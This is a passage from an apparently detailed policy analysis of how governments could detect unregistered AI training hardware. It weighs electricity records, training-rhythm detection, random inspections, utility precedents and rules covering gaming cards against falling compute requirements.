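Other businesses also use 10 MW of electricity day and night, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. These mines are the closest match to AI data centers because they are also buildings full of computers, and some could house AI hardware instead.

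At around 1 MW, the look-alikes are large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, and telephone exchanges. Ordinary data centers are also numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten use one estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

An inspector can rule out many of these sites from public records or a short visit. A cold store, for example, has a loading dock and food inside. A bitcoin mine takes more care, because the inspector has to check that the machines contain mining chips and not GPUs. At 10 MW and above, there are few enough candidates to check every one.

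Training also has a rhythm that may distinguish it from other loads. At each step, all the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe a program that detects this rhythm and follows it as its frequency drifts. They simulate the power use of a data center running one large job and several smaller ones. According to Parshall, they find that a meter at the site can distinguish training from inference, the use of finished models.

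Parshall tested the idea with recorded power data from real training jobs. In one job, 16 H100s repeated a ten-second cycle, drawing about 11 kW for almost six seconds and then 8.6 kW for four and a half. Parshall added these recordings to measurements from two Californian research campuses and looked for the cycle in the combined signal. The results ranged from success in every hour to no better than chance, depending on the job, the building's wiring and how much other equipment shared the line.

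False alarms would make a national search for the rhythm impractical today. Parshall aimed for one false alarm per line per day, but some lines produced many more. Even at the intended rate, monitors on the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States would raise 6 million false alarms a month. For now, the method is better suited to checking a site that inspectors already suspect. It might rule out mines, which didn't show the rhythm in Parshall's simulations, but nobody has tested that on a real mine.

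The tests are in the paper's appendices, which Parshall calls "mass-produced claudeslop", meaning that the AI model Claude wrote them. The appendices are unusually detailed and report many failures, but they need more checking than the main text.

### Clusters that share a larger customer's meter

A load factor is useful only if the cluster has its own meter. A cluster inside a factory or hospital may add too little to the site's electricity use to show up in the meter data. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice a cluster that uses at least a fifth as much electricity as the whole site, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites are large enough for 16 H100s to fall below that threshold.

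Inspectors would then have to choose sites at random. They don't need to find every cluster, because discovering one would expose the training run. Parshall calculates how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 131 clusters of 16 H100s in that time. If inspectors visit 2.26% of the 235,000 sites, each cluster has a 97.74% chance of escaping, and the chance that all of them escape is

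0.9774¹³¹ ≈ 0.05

This takes about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year. The table shows how the number changes with the size of the run. The last column is for inspectors who don't know how large the clusters are and have to cover every size from 16 to 2,048 H100s.

| Training run (FLOP) | Clusters of 16 H100s needed | Inspections a year if inspectors know the cluster size | Inspections a year if they don't |
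|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs take fewer inspections to find because they use more clusters, any of which might be discovered. Parshall estimates that each cluster also needs repairs about once a year. A larger run therefore involves more technicians, electricians and landlords who might report it. Fewer than a thousand sites use enough electricity to hide a cluster of 2,048 H100s, which draws 3.3 MW. Only about fifty could hide the 20,000 H100s that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need in one place.

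The method fails for small runs. By the same formula, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would need only two clusters of 16 H100s, and detecting it would take about 90,000 inspections a year. Random inspections could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not the draft's limit of 10²⁴.

All these numbers assume that every visit to the right site succeeds. If half of these visits failed, inspectors would need to make about twice as many inspections. That number would roughly double again if the utilities' screening worked only as well as the simple version Parshall tested. This version looked for lasting increases in monthly electricity use, and it missed 17% to 26% of the clusters that Parshall's main calculation treats as found. With both problems, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in clusters of unknown size would take around 27,000 inspections a year.

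The same method applies to the earlier example of 208 sites with 48 RTX 4090s each. If all the sites shared meters with larger customers, 3,400 random inspections during the year-long run would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With both problems, inspectors would need about 13,000. These are upper estimates, because fewer businesses could absorb a 50 kW load than a 26 kW one. If the sites had their own meters, the steady load would probably reveal most of them.

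Utilities already carry out inspections on a larger scale. Parshall reports that Endesa, a Spanish electricity company, made about 428,000 fraud checks in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. However, checking a meter takes much less time than searching a hospital or factory, and an inspector looking for computers needs the right to enter rooms that have nothing to do with the meter.

### How utilities have found hidden loads

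The best precedent comes from British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing around 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, equal to about 1.6% of sales by BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 growing sites and that a typical one drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s. If ventilation and cooling used as much electricity as one American study suggests, there were fewer, larger sites, perhaps 1,200 to 1,700.

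BC Hydro installed smart meters and looked for suspicious patterns in their data. It later added energy balancing, which compares the electricity entering a line with the total recorded by customers' meters. If the gap is larger than normal losses, someone is taking electricity. By December 2015 the company had 9,116 measurement points on its lines, most of them on equipment it already owned. It reported that the smart-meter program as a whole had cut theft by more than 80%.

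Energy balancing explains only a small part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro didn't begin to connect its line sensors to the system until October 2014. Balancing also detects only unpaid electricity use, so it would miss a cluster with a paid account, which would add the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

Utilities have also identified heavy users who paid their bills. Sacramento's utility sent police lists of homes that used a lot of electricity, and between 2014 and 2023 it lowered the threshold from 7,000 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW. A cluster of 16 H100s uses seven times that much. In Chelan County, Washington, which has cheap hydroelectric power, the utility watched for sustained jumps in use and had identified 28 unauthorized cryptocurrency mines by spring 2018. Most AI clusters would be on commercial accounts,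 though, and the utility would have no reason of its own to investigate a business that pays for what it uses.

National crackdowns on mining have had mixed results. China banned it in 2021 and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use, but that September it still had about 22% of the Bitcoin network's computing power, according to Cambridge University's data. Iran seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, but an official estimated that 700,000 were still running. Both governments could obtain electricity records and send inspectors without any treaty, yet many small sites continued to operate.

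Data analysis is also only one source of leads on electricity theft. In a 2013 British survey of five electricity suppliers, it produced 8% of leads, while meter readers produced 26% and tip-offs, police and other sources together produced 24%. Most British homes did not yet have smart meters at the time.

### One card in each home

An RTX 4090 under full load draws 450 watts, and the rest of the computer perhaps another 150. Running day and night, the computer would raise an average American household's use from 1.2 to 1.8 kW, which is less than half of Sacramento's threshold. If it trained for only eight hours a day, the average increase would be 0.2 kW. An electric car or a heat pump can easily add more.

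The methods described so far are all meant to find a facility, and in this case there is none. A computer that gives off 0.6 kW of heat needs no special cooling, since an ordinary portable heater gives off more than twice as much. A household running one still uses more electricity in the evening and less at night, so its load factor stays well below that of a training cluster.

The training rhythm is also too weak to detect from the power lines. In Parshall's recordings, each H100's power rose and fell by 0.15 to 0.5 kW, depending on the job. To be detected in most hours, the variation had to be at least about 0.5 kW, which is more than an RTX 4090's entire rated power. For the job with the largest swings, it had to be at least twice that. A fast enough meter in the home might pick up the cycle, but the great majority of installed US meters record at most once a minute.

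About 11,000 RTX 4090s could, under ideal conditions, perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. In one hall, they would draw about 11 MW including cooling, enough for satellites to detect. Spread across 11,000 homes, they would draw 6.6 MW in total, and each home's power use would rise by no more than a new appliance might add.

A lower threshold for homes would flag far more innocent households than training nodes. It would also face legal obstacles, because US law protects homes from searches more strongly than it protects businesses. Even Sacramento's threshold of 3.8 kW led to a privacy lawsuit.

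Investigators have found scattered computers by combining power data with internet data. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, a utility cut off the internet in two villages without warning, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 cryptocurrency mining machines draw. The machines had stopped because mining needs a constant connection. The test would work less well on low-communication training, in which a computer can keep working for hours between exchanges of data.

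In Jiangsu province, Chinese regulators searched internet traffic rather than electricity data. They looked for connections to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work, and found 4,502 addresses with an average load of only 2.4 kW. About a fifth belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose computers had been hijacked. The regulators knew which pools to look for, and investigators could do the same with a training network that recruits volunteers in public. They would first have to learn about a private network in some other way.

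## Choosing what to record and what to look for

A government can watch for untracked hardware without registering every gaming card. It can ask dealers about large purchases, search for buildings that use a lot of electricity, or encourage people who know about a secret project to report it. How well each approach works depends on where the cards are.

### What each method would notice

The table compares four arrangements. The chip accounting column assumes that records cover recent datacenter accelerators, as they do in most proposals. Human sources include whistleblowers, staff interviewed by inspectors, and intelligence agencies' contacts.

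| Arrangement | Chip accounting | Facility detection | Human sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 gaming cards in one hall | No, unless the rules cover all chip types or dealers report bulk sales | Probably, from cooling equipment and a steady load of about 10 MW | Probably, through suppliers, builders and technicians |
| 10,000 retired A100s in one hall | Only if the previous owners had to report the sale | Probably, from the same signs at about 9 MW | Probably, and the sellers know too |
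| 208 rooms with 48 gaming cards each | No, because each room is at or below the proposed limits | Partly: electricity records show rooms with their own meters, but not those on shared ones | Probably, because so many people install, repair and house the machines |
| 11,000 homes with one card each | No | No | Yes if the network recruits in public, doubtful if it is private |

A hall of gaming cards and a hall of retired AI accelerators look alike from outside, but the chips leave different records when they are sold. Gaming cards pass through distributors and shops that have no duty to record the buyer. Retired accelerators come from data centers, which are far fewer and usually keep lists of their equipment. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval for any transfer of AI chips, so officials would know about a sale of old servers in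 advance. The requirement would not help them find chips that left their first owner before the rules began.

Rules based on cluster size work least well for small clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that low-communication training weakens any rule that limits only cluster size. Baker and colleagues expect that when developers split training across small clusters, two methods will still work. These are whistleblower programs and records that follow each chip from the factory to its current owner. Nobody keeps such records for gaming cards, so of the two methods, only whistleblower programs can currently cover them.

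There are usually many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers publicly named: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction workers and suppliers. A project spread over hundreds of rooms might employ fewer researchers, but it would need more technicians and landlords. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but weak against governments, since one country's program can't easily reach insiders in another.

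The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports. A hall full of legally bought gaming cards would not break export rules, so a program meant to find one would also have to reward reports of unauthorized training.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine the methods for monitoring AI chips. They think human sources could still work because such a network would involve many accomplices. But owners can report a network only if they know what it is doing, and the owners of the hijacked computers in Jiangsu did not know.

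### Why a memory test can overlook gaming cards

A memory limit mainly extends tracking to old accelerators and places little burden on law-abiding users. Rahman points out that ordinary research workstations and standard eight-GPU servers have well under 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. But the limit covers gaming cards only if it counts their type of memory.

Training accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. This memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory (GDDR), in separate chips soldered onto the board around the processor.

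Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognize AI chips by features such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. An RTX 4090 has these circuits but no high-bandwidth memory, so monitoring the companies that make this memory would not reveal RTX 4090s.

The same problem affects limits on clusters. Rahman proposes a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and deliberately leaves out farms of graphics cards that render images. Scher and colleagues use the same number but count accelerator memory of any kind. A hall of 10,000 RTX 4090s contains 240,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is 188 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft but counts as zero under Rahman's definition. Some datacenter cards, including Nvidia's A40 and L40S, also use graphics memory and would not be counted under a limit on high-bandwidth memory.

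Graphics memory goes into tens of millions of gaming cards a year, nearly all of them harmless. It therefore makes more sense for inspectors to follow only high-bandwidth memory from the factory, and to count both kinds in the finished cluster.

### Other measures and what they cost

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. This would miss anyone who buys a few cards at a time, unless dealers identify buyers and someone adds up their purchases. Rahman compares identifying buyers and adding up their purchases to how banks and regulators look for customers who split payments to stay under a reporting limit.

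Adding up purchases means keeping records on people who have done nothing unusual. A government could limit the records to purchases of cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which make up about 2% of all gaming cards. Private second-hand sales would still go unrecorded.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and offering them computing time over the internet instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centers. That is reasonable for a company that occasionally needs an H100, but applying it to gaming cards would mean refusing to sell them to gamers, their intended buyers.

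**Certified destruction.** Scher and colleagues' draft would let owners scrap AI chips only under supervision and bar them from salvaging or reselling parts without permission. The ban on salvage matters because repair shops in Asia already recover chips from dead boards. The cost would fall on the second-hand market. If about 630,000 of the A100s sold before 2022 still work and would each fetch $2,000, they are worth roughly $1.3 billion. Owners could still sell to declared facilities, so they would lose only part of that, but universities and small companies would lose a source of cheap hardware. Data centers retire chips in large batches, so inspectors could check thousands in one visit.

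**Checks on bulk buyers.** IAPS recommends that the US government require card makers to investigate their customers before it grants them an exception from export licensing. A few American companies dominate the market, so they are easy to supervise, but the checks must also cover the distributors who deal with buyers. At launch prices, 10,000 RTX 4090s would cost $16 million, and an order that large justifies questioning the buyer. Most of these checks would find a legitimate use, because computer makers, gaming cafés and animation studios also buy in bulk.

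These checks need staff, and IAPS described the export bureau as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools. At the time, the bureau was asking for $223 million for 2025, up from $191 million, to cover all of its work.

**Warranties and driver terms.** Nvidia bans the use of its gaming drivers in data centers. To reinforce the ban, IAPS wants makers to void the warranty of cards they suspect are in data centers in countries of concern, and to refuse those owners support and software updates. These measures would cost the makers almost nothing but are unlikely to stop a determined buyer. A workshop that moves the chip to a new board has already given up the warranty, and researchers at Tsinghua University modified Nvidia's driver to remove one of its restrictions. The terms mainly deter companies and universities that want to comply with the license.

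**Utility reports.** Electricity companies could report commercial customers with a high and unusually steady load. These reports work for every type of chip, regardless of who sold it or when. Customers would lose some privacy, although a utility would need to name only those who meet both criteria. The follow-up is a bigger problem, because it might require about 7,000 visits in the United States. For comparison, Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. A country's own authorities would have to make most of the visits, and foreign inspectors could at best check a sample.

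Once inspectors find a hall of gaming cards, they have to monitor it. Barnett would require new AI chips to prove their location in order to work, but cards already sold have no such mechanism. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about monitoring known chips partly because their analysis leaves out older and general-purpose chips without built-in security. For gaming cards, inspectors would need cameras, external power and network meters, or regular visits. If those were not enough, inspectors could order the owner to switch the hall off.

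### The case for leaving the hardware out

Supporters of a narrow scheme can point out that little of this hardware is usable. Gaming cards hold about 12% of the world's AI computing power, but most of them have too little memory for large models and are in private homes. Low-communication training does not change how much computation a model needs, as Kryś and colleagues stress, so the developers with the most chips keep their advantage. An inspectorate with limited staff might do better to look for modern accelerators without a known owner, which amount to about a million H100-equivalents.

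Even a tiny share of the world's computing power can be enough for a large training run. A hall of 10,000 RTX 4090s is about as fast as 1,700 H100s, or 0.003% of the world total, but it could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

Privacy is a stronger reason not to register gaming cards. Registering around 150 million of them would involve more people than any other part of an AI agreement, and almost none of those people train models. A scheme that angers so many people might also lose the political support it needs to inspect large data centers.

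But this objection hardly applies outside homes, where cards are installed together in halls. A rule covering any cluster above a certain size, whatever chips it uses, would not apply to a household with one gaming computer. It would affect large gaming cafés and studios, which could register once and accept an occasional visit.

### Small amounts and measurement error

Baker and colleagues warn that verification may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, because it often relies on samples and approximations. If inspectors could measure the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents to within 1%, their margin of error would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 300 times the computing power of the gaming hall.

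Inspectors look for missing chips by checking serial numbers against a register rather than by comparing totals, so a single missing accelerator is a discrepancy even if the overall count is uncertain. This doesn't work for gaming cards, because no register lists them.

Small violations can also add up. A developer might combine unreported work in a declared data center with undeclared hardware, and each part could be too small to trigger an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the amount that the agreement is meant to prevent. This margin would also allow for some untracked gaming cards, but it would mean more false alarms and more facilities to check.

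### When today's frontier comes within reach

The amount of computation needed for a given capability falls every year as algorithms and training data improve. Barnett writes that developers can then train dangerous models below the legal training limit, so governments have to lower it, and that clusters too small to monitor eventually become large enough to train such models. He thinks controlling AI through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

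Nobody knows well how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 finding that it falls two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least computation any model has used to reach each level of capability halves every two months.

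Estimates based on individual models are fragile because so few models are suitable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this approach could produce a rate of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year.

Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the upper bound for most Claude models of 2026, and suppose that the need falls threefold a year. The hall of 10,000 RTX 4090s performs a fifth of that amount in a year. The need will have fallen to the hall's capacity after

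log(10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²⁵)) ÷ log(3) = log(5) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.5 years

The owner could start in mid-2028 and finish a year later. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and pools. The figure for the 208 rooms allows for the loss from averaging so many copies of the model, and the figure for the 16 H100s uses the optimistic assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft.

| Pool | FLOP in a year | Years to wait if the need falls 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
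|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall of 10,000 RTX 4090s | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 208 rooms with 48 RTX 4090s each | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One unregistered cluster of 16 H100s | 5 × 10²³ | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| One RTX 4090 | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 14.9 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The last row is only arithmetic, because a single card has room to train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, and the capability would have to fit in a model that small. For the larger pools, the rate matters more than the exact number of cards. At threefold a year, doubling the number of cards in the hall would bring the date forward by about eight months, and a twofold error in the hall's estimated speed would shift the date by the same amount.

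Facilities also become harder to see as the computing needed for a given capability falls. An RTX 4090 hall that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in a year draws about 52 MW. If that need falls threefold a year, a hall for the same capability would draw 17 MW after one year and 6 MW after two, which is below the size that satellites are known to detect. Scher and Thiergart also cite an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year in chips' computing speed per watt. With both trends combined, a site that always used the latest chips would need almost five times less power each year.

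### How far to trust the falling-compute argument

Some of the measured progress may not be available to small pools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports from the same study that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

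If future improvements depended on scale as strongly, a run a fifth as large would get about half the gain. That would delay the hall by months rather than years. The effect would be much larger for a single card or an unregistered cluster, which are further from the frontier. However, the study ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated from there to 10²³.

A pool's owner also needs good data and training methods. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better data and from training models on the output of stronger ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. The published rates describe what the most efficient developers achieved with their data and methods, and someone working in secret may be a year or more behind them. That lag would push back every date in the table, but the trend would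 continue.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before everyone else has those capabilities. This is a serious argument for a narrow scheme, because gaming cards would only reach capabilities that defenders had already had time to study. But it depends on the defenses being ready in time. At tenfold a year, defenders would have about eight months before the hall could start.

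Governments could also try to slow the trend by restricting AI research, as Scher and colleagues' draft proposes. If the need fell only 1.5-fold a year, it would take four years to fall to what the hall can supply. Such restrictions would be difficult to enforce, and Barnett notes that they would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Fitting the exemption to the scheme

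An analyst can decide what to leave out by working backward from the scheme's purpose. Suppose the scheme has to keep the capability of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models out of reach for three years. The next table shows the smallest hall of RTX 4090s that could then match such a run within a year.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Computation needed after three years (FLOP) | RTX 4090s needed | Power with cooling |
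|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 | 6 MW |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 2 MW |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 50 | 50 kW |

In the first two cases, the scheme can safely ignore single cards and small offices, but it can't ignore halls. It should count every type of chip in a cluster and use electricity records, because satellites may miss halls of this size. Checking bulk buyers would also help, because few people have an ordinary reason to buy thousands of cards.

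In the tenfold case, the 50 cards are about the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone own without registering. Lowering the limit would require small businesses and some hobbyists to register, and would gain only a little more time. A government that expects progress this fast should not count on hardware tracking alone to protect it for three years.

A scheme meant to control the use of finished models can't exempt small clusters. Barnett estimates that the largest freely downloadable models take up around one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 42 RTX 4090s. He argues for preventing the training of dangerous models because controlling everyone who could run one would be much harder.

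A scheme to limit AI training can reasonably leave single graphics cards in homes unregistered, because registration would be most intrusive there and would not show which cards were being used to train a model.

Governments can tighten an exemption later if progress turns out to be fast. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the cluster limit for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. A longer change would need approval from the United States and China. Inspectors would see how quickly algorithms improve because they would monitor the medium-sized training runs that the draft permits.

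Sales are much harder to reconstruct later than to record as they happen. Barnett warns that the spread of AI hardware may be effectively irreversible, and waiting for old cards to fail would not solve the problem. If half the cards in a hall failed over five years while the computation needed to match today's frontier fell by two-thirds each year, the remaining cards could supply about 120 times as large a share of that computation as the full hall can now. A government that exempts gaming cards today could still have dealers record bulk sales, so that inspectors would know where to start if it later lowered the limit.
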